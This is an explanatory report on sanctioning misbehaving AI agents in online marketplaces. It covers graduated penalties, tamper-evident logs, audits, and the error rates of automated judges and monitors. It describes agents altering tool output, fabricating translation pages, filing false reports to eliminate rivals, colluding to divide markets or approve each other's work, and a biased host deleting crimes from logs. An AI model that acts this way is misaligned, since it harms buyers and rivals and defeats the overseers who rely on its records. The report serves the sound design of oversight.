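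Buyers may stay cautious even after the marketplace lifts a restriction. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured trust by how much less often AI agents checked a team-mate with a good record. The more capable models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85 per cent. After a failure, trust returned more slowly than it had formed, and a cluster of failures did more lasting damage than the same number spread out. This would hurt an honest seller whose broken file reader causes many failures at once more than a seller that quietly pads a lease every week. The marketplace could help the honest seller by publishing the cause of the failures and the result of the repair test.

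### Permanent exclusion after the model changes

Idowu and colleagues distinguish three degrees of exclusion. An agent may first lose access to valuable trades, then be suspended from the market for a fixed period, and finally be banned permanently. A slightly altered copy, such as "Model A" relaunched as "Model A.1", can evade the permanent ban.

A permanent ban on the old configuration is still worthwhile because it stops a careless operator from reinstalling it and does no harm to an honest one, who doesn't need the broken version back. The ban should also cover the operator if a manager ordered the padding, because the new model will receive the same order. If the old model invented pages without the company's knowledge, replacing it removes the reason to restrict the operator.

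Human regulators sometimes sanction managers directly. Idowu and colleagues cite an Australian price-fixing case in which a court fined two waste companies and barred their former chief executives from managing any corporation for five years. A manager can escape a ban on a company by creating a new one, but a ban on the manager still applies. A marketplace can impose such a ban only if it, or a registry it trusts, can identify the managers.

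The most severe sanction on Johnson's ladder is permanent exclusion. This suits theft in a marketplace that can recognise the operator. Where new names are easy to get, a permanently excluded operator will return under a new one, and buyers will no longer see its record. Such a marketplace could instead let an excluded operator reapply after a year, under its old name and with a deposit that covers everything it could steal.

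## How can violations be proved, and can agents abuse the reporting system?

Before a marketplace can penalise the translation company, it has to establish that the lease contains false pages and that the company's agent put them there. Five kinds of evidence could help, and all of them have gaps:

| Evidence | What it could show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction logs | The file reader extracted 30 pages and the agent delivered 40 | Whether a fluent page is a faithful translation |
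| Audits | The agent invents pages in a test lease | Faults that the test does not trigger |
| Client complaints | The law firm found a clause that is not in the original | Errors that the buyer never notices |
| Peer reports | A rival saw the agent advertise a skill it lacks | Private dealings between the agent and its customers |
| Automated judges | The translation does not match the original | Violations that look like good service |

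### Logs and audits

An operator accused of cheating usually holds the logs. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, describe a log that neither the agent nor its operator can quietly rewrite. For the translation company it might work like this:

1. The company promises that its agent will never deliver more pages than its file reader extracted, and deposits money behind the promise.
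2. Software records every action the agent takes. After each one, it sends the customer a signed fingerprint of the log so far.
3. A customer who suspects a violation files a claim with a deposit.
4. The company has three days to hand over the full log. If the log is late or does not match the fingerprint, the customer wins.
5. An independent verifier runs a program that checks the promise against the log. The customer then receives a payout and the deposit back, or the company keeps the deposit.

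Agents sometimes tamper with records. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI agents that attacked the Hugging Face platform. Agents had altered their tools' output in about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined.

In three sets of tests, the system detected 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained a violation and wrongly flagged 6.7 per cent of those that did not. It caught more than 90 per cent of successful attacks in a test with clearly forbidden actions, but only 16 to 19 per cent of violating runs in simulated customer service, where customers often gave consent in ordinary conversation. When the researchers made the customer-service agents record consent in a fixed format, detection rose to about 60 per cent. The method costs less than a cent per session, but it works only for rules that a program can check, and it depends on the operator installing the recording software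 honestly.

Audits can find violations that no customer has complained about. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, trained a small language model to pose as a customer of a flight-booking agent that had to follow 20 rules. The trained auditors exposed violations of 55 per cent of the rules, compared with 5 per cent for a fixed set of scripted conversations. They saw only what a customer would see, so an open marketplace could use the same method on agents whose inner workings are secret. However, the training rewarded the auditors for provoking violations, so their findings show that an agent can break a rule but not how often it does so with ordinary customers. The findings are therefore better grounds for demanding a repair than for recording an offence.

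### Complaints without a purchase

A complaint is weak evidence if the complainant may never have bought anything. Xiong and colleagues found that only 6.2 per cent of reviewers in the ERC-8004 registry on Base had ever sent a payment of the type that x402 uses for USDC.

The registry's own summary function takes a plain average and accepts almost any number as a score, so one false complaint can ruin a good record. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

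Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting scores to a fixed range, combining them with a median or similar measure, and tying each rating to a payment or task. These changes would stop the cheapest attacks, but a rival could still become eligible to complain by buying a single six-dollar translation.

### Why mistakes cost more higher up the ladder

The translation company handles 100 orders a day, 25 of them scanned leases, and makes $2 on each. If it has done nothing wrong, a mistaken sanction costs it roughly this much:

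| Mistaken sanction | Cost to the company |
|---|---|
| Warning | Time spent looking for a fault that does not exist |
| Forfeited bond | $20 |
| One-week ban on scanned leases | $350 |
| 30-day suspension | $6,000 |
| Permanent exclusion | $73,000 a year |

Mistaken exclusions are also the hardest sanctioning errors to discover, because an excluded agent has no new orders to audit. An agent that was wrongly warned still takes orders, and later audits of those orders can clear it.

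At the detection and error rates Hua and colleagues measured, most findings of a violation could be false. If 5 per cent of orders involve a violation, the marketplace would correctly flag about 32 of every 1,000 orders and wrongly flag about 64. Only about one in three flagged orders would involve a violation, which is enough reason to have someone read the lease but not to suspend the seller.

### Agents that report their rivals

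Heavy sanctions also make false reports more attractive. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let language-model agents report one another in three simulated environments where a report could eliminate a competitor:

- Marketing: agents write posts to promote their products, and 64 simulated users vote for their favourites. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising standards, forbid deceptive claims.
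- Chatbots: two agents answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. The rules come from OpenAI's policies.
- Fishing: agents share a lake of 3,000 fish, and each can catch up to 100 per round. If the stock falls below 100, the fishery closes for good.

The researchers tested four kinds of bad agent in three environments and ran each of the 12 settings with 8 random seeds. Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds, and half the agents were good and half were bad. One kind of bad agent came from a model trained further on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the environments. The other three kinds had instructions to win at all costs. One set of instructions didn't mention reports, another included a hint that the rules could help remove rivals, and the third included an explicit order to file reports against rivals.

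In the simplest version, any report immediately removed the accused agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the simulation. The agents trained on bad advice and insecure code began filing false reports, although nobody had trained or told them to. One marketing agent decided to report a rival with a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones in the marketing and chatbot environments.

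In the fishing environment, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was also self-interested, since removing a greedy fisher leaves more fish for everyone else. But agents instructed to win at all costs filed false reports that eliminated most of the fishing agents within three rounds.

A market for translations is more like the first two environments. When a marketplace removes a translation seller, rivals can win that seller's customers whether or not the seller was honest.

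### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt scored five mechanisms by how well each removed agents that had broken a rule while sparing those that had not. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. The averages here weight all 12 settings equally.

| Mechanism | What happens after a report | Worst score | Average score | Settings in first or second place |
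|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The accused is removed | 0.74 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Checked | A small language model reviews the accused's recent actions and removes it only for a clear violation | 0.92 | 2.2 | 3 |
| Backfire | The same check, but a rejected report removes the reporter | 0.72 | 3.0 | 6 |
| RepVote | The check takes place only when the accusers have enough combined credibility | 1.25 | 2.6 | 4 |
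| EscRepVote | The same as RepVote, but each further false report costs the reporter more credibility | 1.77 | 2.8 | 11 |

Checking reports helps, even with a very small model. Checked scored higher than Naive in 11 of the 12 settings and tied with it, to two decimal places, in the other. But a liar whose report fails the check loses nothing and can try again in the next round.

Backfire removes such liars. It has the highest average score because it did very well against agents that the researchers had encouraged to abuse reports, but it had the worst score of all, 0.72, in the chatbot environment with agents trained on bad advice and insecure code. Good agents sometimes make mistaken reports, and the small model sometimes rejects accurate ones. Backfire removes the reporter in both cases.

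EscRepVote is the safest choice for a marketplace that does not know what kind of abuse to expect. It also used less computing for checks than Checked in 8 of the 12 settings, because reports from agents with little credibility often did not trigger a check.

Small differences between the scores mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt raised the penalty factor for false reports from 1 to 3, 5 and then 7, the score in one setting went from 4.43 to 3.13, 6.61 and then 3.64. They attribute such jumps to chance differences between runs.

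### How a false reporter loses credibility

Under RepVote and EscRepVote, a reporter with v valid reports has a credibility of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + penalty).

A new reporter therefore starts with a credibility of 2/3. The small model examines an accused agent once its accusers' combined credibility reaches 2/3, so a single report from a new reporter is enough.

RepVote adds 1 to the penalty for each false report. A fixed penalty factor of 3 would add 3 each time. EscRepVote adds 3 for the first false report, 6 for the second, 9 for the third and so on. After five valid and five false reports, the results are:

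| Rule | Total penalty | Credibility | Such reporters needed to trigger a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepVote | 5 | 7/13 = 0.54 | 2 |
| Fixed factor of 3 | 15 | 7/23 = 0.30 | 3 |
| EscRepVote | 45 | 7/53 = 0.13 | 6 |

The escalation makes it much harder to hide false reports among accurate ones. An agent that files 300 reports can include up to 100 false ones under RepVote, 42 with the fixed factor, and 9 under EscRepVote before it becomes less credible than a newcomer.

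The rising penalty applies only to the reporter's credibility. The sanction for the accused is always removal, even for a first violation, and EscRepVote never removes anyone for filing a false report. The experiment therefore supports tracking the reliability of accusers over time, but it does not test a ladder of sanctions for sellers. Ye and Steinhardt leave milder penalties, such as limits on activity and temporary suspension, to future work. They expect these to reduce the harm from false positives but also to weaken deterrence.

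An open marketplace would have to change the rule. In the simulations, nobody could return under a new name, but in a real market, a reporter whose credibility has fallen to 0.13 could register again and return to 0.67. Reports from newcomers should therefore count for little unless they come with a verified purchase or a deposit.

The rule is also too harsh on honest agents that report often. An agent that has filed 1,000 reports, 5 per cent of them mistaken, would have a credibility of 0.95 under RepVote but only 0.20 under EscRepVote, because EscRepVote's penalty grows with the square of the number of mistakes. This hardly matters over 15 rounds, but over several years the marketplace would end up ignoring reports from some of its best informants. Giving mistakes less weight as they age would prevent this.

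### What an accuser should have to risk

The deposit that Hua and colleagues require from claimants discourages false claims, but the right amount depends on how much the accuser could gain. Suppose a rival expects to earn $600 by picking up a tenth of the translation company's orders during a 30-day suspension. If 6.7 per cent of false claims succeed, filing one gains the rival about $40 on average before counting the deposit, so the deposit must exceed $43 to deter it. But few honest buyers would risk that much to dispute a $6 translation.

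If a complainant can win at most a $6 refund, the same calculation gives a deposit of 43 cents. A marketplace should therefore let complaints lead directly to refunds, but rely on its own audit before it suspends anyone. A rival could still use complaints to prompt audits, but an honest seller would usually pass them.

A single customer is unlikely to notice some violations, such as price fixing. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* proposes whistleblower agents that watch for suspicious patterns and earn a bounty when an overseer confirms a report. The bounty gives whistleblowers a reason to exaggerate, so the overseer has to be more reliable than the small model in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations.

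### How often automated judges are wrong

Human reviewers are too expensive for most small disputes, so marketplaces will want language models to judge them. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested such judges on simulated airline and retail customer service. In one case, an agent cancelled a reservation against the airline's policy. The conversation ended politely, and the judge approved it.

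Human reviewers confirmed 11 cases of this kind in a sample of 120. A judge based on GPT-4.1 mini approved 10 or 11 of them, depending on how much of the conversation and policy it could see. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol approved 6 without the policy document. With the document, it rejected all 11, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 cases in which the agent had done everything right.

A simple program that used no language model also caught all 11 by checking whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the log showed one. But it missed 29 of the 53 cases in which the agent handled a change wrongly, mostly because the agent made a change when one was due but got the details or timing wrong. The program also relied on the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change was due, which a marketplace would have to work out for itself.

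Other judges have done better. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment. Its judge found all 57 violations that five human reviewers agreed on, and cleared 10 of the 11 cases they unanimously considered innocent. Most of its false accusations were in cases where the reviewers had disagreed. In a further sample, however, an expert found no violation in 14 of the 50 cases the judge had flagged.

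Im's weaker judges were too lenient, while the *ScopeBench* judge was slightly too strict. A marketplace needs to measure its judge's errors on past disputes with known answers before relying on it. Until then, the judge could pick cases for a person to read, while programs check page counts, payments and delivery times.

### When the judge and the accused share a model

An AI judge may be more lenient towards an agent built on the same language model. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated actions they believed they had taken themselves as safer and more correct than identical actions described neutrally. The effect was strongest when the model had just produced the action.

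Hiding agents' names does little to stop AI judges from favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8 per cent of the bias.

Some apparent favouritism may have another cause. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that a judge whose own answer was wrong may simply find the question hard, and would also misjudge a similar wrong answer from another model. The paper recommends comparing how the judge rates the two wrong answers. The cause makes little difference to the translation company. If its model misreads a Portuguese legal term, a judge built on the same model may misread it too and approve the translation.

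Using a model from another company helps less than one might expect, because models from different companies still share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, but also when they are individually more accurate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but all three were wrong on the same question 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

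Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The three leading models had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. A panel of ten weaker judges, made from five open models with two sets of instructions each, had a correlation of 0.21 and was worth about 3.5. A unanimous vote of ten such judges is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems.

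### Appeals that people can afford

Ostrom's sixth design principle is that users need quick, cheap and local ways to settle disputes with one another and with officials. Automated judges are quick and cheap, but asking the same judge again is a weak form of appeal. In Im's tests, the main judge gave the same verdict the second time in 98.2 per cent of cases.

A second model is better, but still not independent. Suppose two leading models each get 8 per cent of disputes wrong and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. When the first convicts an honest seller, the second will repeat the mistake about 60 per cent of the time:

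0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 ≈ 0.60.

An equally accurate judge with independent errors would repeat only 8 per cent of such mistakes. These error rates come from comparing written answers and could be quite different for marketplace disputes. *CyberJurors* (2026) points out that the evidence in those disputes is often scattered across several rounds of claims and replies.

People are not perfectly consistent either. Im's two human reviewers agreed on whether an agent had followed the policy in only 65 per cent of cases at first, and in 74 per cent after they met to clarify the criteria. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) reports that advanced models closely matched the final votes of token holders in disputes on Polymarket, a prediction market. This suggests a model could replace an expensive vote, but it does not show that the model or the voters would reach the right answer.

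Human review is easiest to justify for the more severe sanctions. If a review costs $30 and a mistaken suspension costs the translation company $6,000, the review is worth paying for whenever it has more than a 0.5 per cent chance of overturning a mistake. It would never be worth paying for to settle a $6 refund. Small refunds could end with the automated ruling, while an operator facing suspension or exclusion should be able to have a person examine the evidence. The operator could pay a deposit to appeal and get it back if the appeal succeeds.

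*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes an imagined appeal of this kind over a €340,000 payment. Three reviewers have 72 hours to examine the agent's records, and they conclude that the agent applied the written rule correctly. Later panels can use the decision as a precedent. But one of the three reviewers works for the company that brought the dispute. A marketplace should exclude reviewers who work for either side or compete with the accused. It should also avoid being the only judge of its own decisions, especially if it keeps part of the forfeited bonds.

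An appeal should also let the operator give reasons that a program comparing a log with a rule would miss, like those of the pole cutters in Hirano. The translation company might show that its customer had asked for ten extra pages of notes, or that the cause was a fault it could not have known about, which should lead to quarantine instead of being treated as an offence.

While an appeal is pending, the marketplace can freeze the bond and keep blocking orders for scanned leases. If the company wins, the marketplace should release the bond, delete the offence and correct any record it has shared with other marketplaces. It should also reduce the credibility of an accuser who lied, but an honest buyer who misread a page should lose very little credibility.

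## Do sanctions change what language-model agents do in experiments?

Escalating sanctions sharply reduced collusion between language-model agents in one large experiment, but in others sanctions had little effect or made matters worse. No experiment has yet shown whether escalation itself helps or whether any reliable fine would work as well.

### Fines for dividing a market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, simulated a market with two firms, each run by a language model. Every round, each firm chose how much to make of the same two products. Prices fell as total output rose. Each firm was prompted to maximise its long-run profit, and the two could not talk to each other. They still often divided the market, with each firm concentrating on a different product.

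The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4. The score rose when the firms specialised more, or when one firm dominated a product more, than independent competition would produce. They tested six pairings of three models from 2025 (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) under three conditions, with 90 runs of each. One condition had no rules, and another put a written ban on collusion in every prompt. In the third, a program watched output and market shares and moved firms up and down a ladder:

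1. Warning. The firm is "under review" but pays nothing.
2. Fine. The firm loses 35 per cent of its profit for the round, rising to 75 and then 100 per cent, with a minimum of $200.
3. Suspension. The firm produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

A firm earned a credit after two clean rounds and could spend it to lower its fine by one level. The researchers set out these rules in a "governance graph", a public file that lists every status a firm can have and every permitted move between them. The program could impose only the penalties in the file, and it logged each one.

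| | No rules | Written ban | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion (score of 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with a score of 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The graduated sanctions lowered the average score for all six pairings. The written ban had no reliable effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it.

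The threat of a fine alone was rarely enough. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, and the first sanction came around the fifth round. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions, so the results mostly reflect the effects of warnings and fines. Some firms responded slowly. By round 25 of one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm had paid $3,028 in fines and reached the 100 per cent rate, but it still had no clean rounds.

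The firms may have been following advice as much as avoiding fines. Every round, each firm received a notice with its status, its number of clean rounds, and advice on how to recover: "Diversify across commodities". The collusion score measures almost exactly that. The written ban also prohibited specialising, but it gave firms no feedback on their own conduct. The experiment did not include a condition with notices but no fines, which would have separated the two effects.

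*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) avoids this problem in its prompt, which tells AI merchants that their sales depend on a star rating but not that false claims lower it. The merchants have to learn the connection from the penalties they receive.

### A ladder among cheats that cannot learn

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested a similar ladder in a setting more like an open marketplace. Eighteen agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. A unit cost 1 point to make and was worth 3 points to an agent that needed it. Agents bartered with their neighbours and could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering their own. Ng and Shen told the agents that they had no obligation to cooperate.

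Each market ran for 200 rounds. Four programmed cheats joined in round 51, four more in round 101 and another eight in round 151, and by the end nearly half the traders were cheats. The sanctions started with a warning, followed by fines of 2, 4 and 6 points and then a three-round suspension. An agent could trigger a sanction by, for example, cheating in more than 40 per cent of its recent trades.

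The table gives the average points per honest agent under the ladder and seven alternatives.

| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out the exchange | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop and add trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Ladder of sanctions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
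| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court that hears complaints | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Punishment by other agents | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Before the cheats arrived, honest agents did exactly as well under the ladder as with communication alone, but by the last 50 rounds they were doing about 13 per cent better. Deterrence cannot explain this difference, because the cheats were programmed to cheat whatever happened to them. If the ladder helped, it probably did so by keeping cheats out of the market for three rounds at a time. The warning and the three fines only delayed that exclusion.

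Overall, the ladder beat communication alone by 6.5 per cent, but Ng and Shen ran each market only once, so the difference could easily be chance. In a later test, they replaced the programmed cheats in the mediated market with language-model agents instructed to sabotage it. The first version of those instructions raised the honest agents' score by 14 per cent.

### When agents have to punish one another

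Punishment by other agents, in which any agent could anonymously spend 1 point to take 3 from another, ranked last. Free-riding, which Ng and Shen blame for the poor result, cannot fully explain it. If every agent had left others to spend the points and nobody had been punished, honest agents should have scored about as well as with communication alone. They scored 41 per cent less, even before the first cheat arrived. Honest agents may have been punishing one another.

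*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied whether agents would spend tokens to punish free-riders. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each agent joined one of two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's project. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally within the group. In one group, members could also spend a token to give another member one token or take away three.

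Punishment was powerful enough to work. If all seven agents joined that group, an agent that kept its 20 tokens gained about 15.4 compared with contributing them:

20 × (1 − 1.6/7) ≈ 15.4.

If each of the other six spent one token on punishing it, it lost 18.

The models gave more rewards than punishments. People in the original version of the experiment gave 1.66 punishments for each reward, while no model gave more than 0.88, and GPT-4o never punished. Some models still cooperated well. Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as many as people did. But o1-mini, an early model trained to reason before answering, contributed only 5.4. It chose the group with punishments only 28 per cent of the time, so it mostly avoided the sanctions instead of responding to them.

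The experiment did not test graduated sanctions, because the game shuffled the agents' labels every round and no agent could recognise a repeat offender. The results for two of the reasoning models also come from single runs.

Reasoning no longer seems to separate cooperative models from selfish ones. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four similar games. Without any mechanism to support cooperation, the newer models nearly always acted selfishly, whether or not they reasoned first, and only the older GPT-4o often cooperated.

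*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested punishment in a public goods game that four agents played for ten rounds. The option to punish did not increase cooperation at any model size, even with one 32-billion-parameter model that aimed its punishments at low contributors.

### Why one agent kept offending

In the simulated town described earlier, the agent called Anchor carried on committing crimes after dozens of sanctions. The other nine agents behaved differently. Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared five runs without enforcement with five in which witness evidence could lead to a sanction, and five in which a signed record proved every reported crime. These are the total crimes:

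| | Anchor | The other nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 152 | 39 |
| Sanctions based on witnesses | 249 | 18 |
| Sanctions based on a signed record | 251 | 9 |

Total crime rose under enforcement because Anchor committed more, while crime by all the other agents fell by more than half. The sanctions themselves probably explain little of that fall, since agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime and reported only 54 of the 527 crimes committed under enforcement. The prompts told all the agents that reported crimes might be proved or always would be, and that warning may have been enough to deter agents with little reason to offend.

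The penalty was also too small to deter an agent that weighed costs and benefits. By the researchers' rough calculation, an act of intimidation gained 80 points of influence, while a proven report cost the offender 210. When agents could report from anywhere, they reported about a third of crimes, so even with certain proof the expected cost was

0.33 × 210 ≈ 69.

With witness evidence, which proved about half of the reported intimidations, it was about 34. The penalty would have had to exceed roughly 240 points with certain proof, or 500 with witnesses, to make the crime unprofitable.

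A larger penalty might still have failed with Anchor. Removing the effects of influence from the game did not clearly reduce crime, and Anchor reasoned that being reported was more of the conflict its profile called for. Offenders also retaliated against the agents that reported them, committing 32 such crimes even when agents could report from anywhere.

As the town illustrates, a marketplace may face agents whose goals its penalties do not affect. If a rival pays an operator to disrupt the market for translations, the operator may not care about losing a $20 bond. The marketplace then has to rely on containment.

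### The ladder or the enforcement?

Few experiments compare a rising penalty with a flat one. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared their ladder of sanctions with no penalties, so the fall in collusion could be due to the fines, the rising rates, the credits or the notices. They varied some of these features in a small preliminary test but did not publish the results.

A flat fine might have worked nearly as well as the ladder. Firms without rules earned about 19 per cent more than firms under the ladder, and the fines themselves probably account for part of that gap. A flat fine of 35 per cent of profit, charged in every round of collusion, would take more than the average firm gained from colluding. Higher rates may still have been useful against firms that gained more than average or that the program caught only some of the time.

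The most direct comparison comes from simpler agents that follow fixed rules. Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues, in *Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions*, a simulation presented at a workshop in 2023, had 90 agents fight their way through 60 levels of increasingly strong enemies. After each victory, the group shared out weapons and potions. Members that broke an agreement to fight could lose their share for a number of levels, under one of three schemes:

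- Fixed: every offence brought the same period of exclusion.
- Dynamic: the group's leader could lengthen the period by one level for a healthy member or shorten it by one for a weak member.
- Graduated: each new offence brought a period one level longer than the last, up to a maximum.

All three schemes worked equally well at the best setting, about four levels. Fixed exclusions of seven levels or more did badly because too many members went without weapons, which weakened the whole group. The graduated scheme kept working with a maximum as high as ten levels, probably because offenders rarely reached it. An agent had to serve exclusions of one, two, three and four levels before it faced a five-level exclusion.

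Blackledge and colleagues conclude that graduated sanctions are the best choice, but their results support only the narrower claim that graduated sanctions are safer when nobody knows the right penalty length in advance. With both schemes set to ten, a first offence brought a ten-level penalty under the fixed scheme but a one-level penalty under the graduated scheme, where ten was the maximum. The graduated scheme therefore did better partly because it was lighter. This advantage matters less in a marketplace with thousands of translation sellers, which can lose one for a month without much harm to anyone else.

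Van Klingeren and Buskens found an advantage for graduated penalties among people, but nobody has repeated their comparison with language models. For now, the harm done by punishing honest agents by mistake is a better reason for a marketplace to choose graduated penalties than any evidence that agents respond better to them.

### Prevention or punishment

Ng and Shen conclude that preventing cheating works better than punishing it. Their mediator is a neutral program that can carry out a trade for both sides. If both agents hand the trade over to it, neither can withhold its goods. The mediator was free, and agents used it for 57.8 per cent of trades.

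Stopping cheats accounts for only part of the mediator's lead. In the first 50 rounds, when there were no cheats, honest agents already scored 41 points more with the mediator than with communication alone. If they had gained the same advantage in every 50 rounds, it would explain 164 of the 347 points by which the mediated market finished ahead.

The mediated market also withstood sabotage. The most damaging saboteurs told honest agents about real trades and added claims that nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. They also flooded the market with tempting offers. Trade between honest agents fell by 28.5 per cent over 50 rounds, but their final score of 1,350 was only 13.3 per cent lower than with programmed cheats. It was still higher than the score under the ladder with those simpler cheats.

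Tewolde and colleagues also found that a mediator worked well, but so did a form of penalty. They measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation each mechanism achieved:

| Mechanism | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Access to a partner's record and its past partners' records | 23% |
| Access to a partner's record only | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
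| Mediator | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

Under a contract, the players agreed in advance on payments that depended on what each did, and the game collected the payments automatically. A payment that a player must make for acting selfishly works much like a fine.

Contracts did much worse in Ng and Shen's market, where agents had to negotiate one for each trade. Agents rejected or ignored about 30 per cent of the proposed contracts and broke 21 per cent of those that came due. The market completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 under communication alone. The two worst mechanisms there, the court and punishment by other agents, both required an agent to spend its own points before a cheat could be punished. This suggests that a marketplace should apply penalties automatically and at its own expense, rather than depend on a customer with six dollars at stake to initiate them.

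The mediator's task was easy because the goods were simple units that a program could count. Like an automated escrow evaluator, it would have difficulty detecting invented pages in a translation, so a marketplace would still need penalties for such fabrication.

Prevention also depends on who runs the controls. In another study of the simulated town, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them host the platform. There were no crimes when the host was honest, but when the researchers programmed it to favour its own agents, it let through 71 crimes and deleted them from the log. It also rejected all 42 complaints and upheld all 55 of its own agents' false reports. The other organisations' agents kept complaining, and none proposed removing any of the host's agents.

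The same tricks failed when every organisation independently checked each action against a shared record. The researchers designed the system, so they had an interest in the result, but they registered their predictions in advance and published their data. A marketplace that sells its own translations alongside those of outside sellers has the same conflict of interest as the host.

### Agents that return under a new name

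No published experiment appears to have tested language-model agents under graduated sanctions while letting them return under new names. The two firms in the collusion experiment and the residents of the town stayed the same throughout. In the truth-warrant experiment described earlier, sellers could change their brand for free, but the buyers were people and the only penalty was losing the deposit.

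This gap matters because the theory behind graduated sanctions assumes a continuous record. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) gives a simple model in which a player's penalty grows with the number of times it has defected. The paper predicts that AI agents that plan ahead will avoid even lightly punished offences, because each one raises the penalty for the next. But the firms studied by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues could have avoided every fine if they had been able to re-register for free after each warning.

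The closest evidence is about replacing agents, rather than renaming them. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes pairs of agents that had learned to approve each other's work on too little evidence. The researchers replaced one agent in some pairs and both in others, while still rewarding collusion. With Gemini, collusion returned within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs when one experienced colluder remained, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. With GPT-6-Luna, the figures were 15 of 30 and 2 of 15. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was built on a different model. Excluding one of two colluding sellers may therefore do little if the other keeps trading with its memory intact.

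Buyers' agents may also trust sellers with new names too much. In the reputation games run by Tewolde and colleagues, models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. Partners lacked a history only at the start, when nobody had one, so this does not show how the models would treat a newcomer among established traders. But if buyers' agents behaved the same way in a marketplace, a banned seller would lose few customers by returning under a new name, and the marketplace would have to impose newcomers' dues itself.

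## What do operating marketplaces do about misbehaving agents now?

In the main disputes of 2026, large marketplaces blocked whole AI agent products instead of applying graduated sanctions, so customers whose agents had done nothing wrong also lost access. The same companies give human sellers scores, warnings and appeals.

### Amazon's block on Muse

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop for its user, in early September 2026. Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from the service and blocked the agent when Meta refused. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. *Amazon asks Meta to remove it from the Muse AI agent experience* (James, 2026) reports that Amazon also complained that it had received no advance notice and had never authorised Muse. Amazon was objecting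 to how Muse entered the store and what it might do there, rather than to a particular fraud.

Amazon now blocks customers who try to use Meta's AI agent, Muse, and shows them an automatic message about unauthorised access (Kitson, 2026, *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent*). Meta had a chance to withdraw before the block, but its users could not avoid the block by shopping carefully.

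*Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (Neely, 2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, says Meta replied that a shop that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer behind it. *Online Shopping Platforms Turn Against Third-Party AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up personal agents. He also said that more than a quarter of Muse's users made an average purchase of over $200. If all 10 million were active, the buyers among them would have spent at least $500 million, even with only one purchase each.

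Amazon has a commercial reason to keep Muse out because it offers its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping. It also runs Buy for Me, an agent that can look for branded goods sold elsewhere. James describes Amazon as "no stranger to the opt-out approach", in which an agent shops at a store unless the owner objects. Yet Amazon responded to Muse by saying that outside agents should respect a store's decision about whether to take part.

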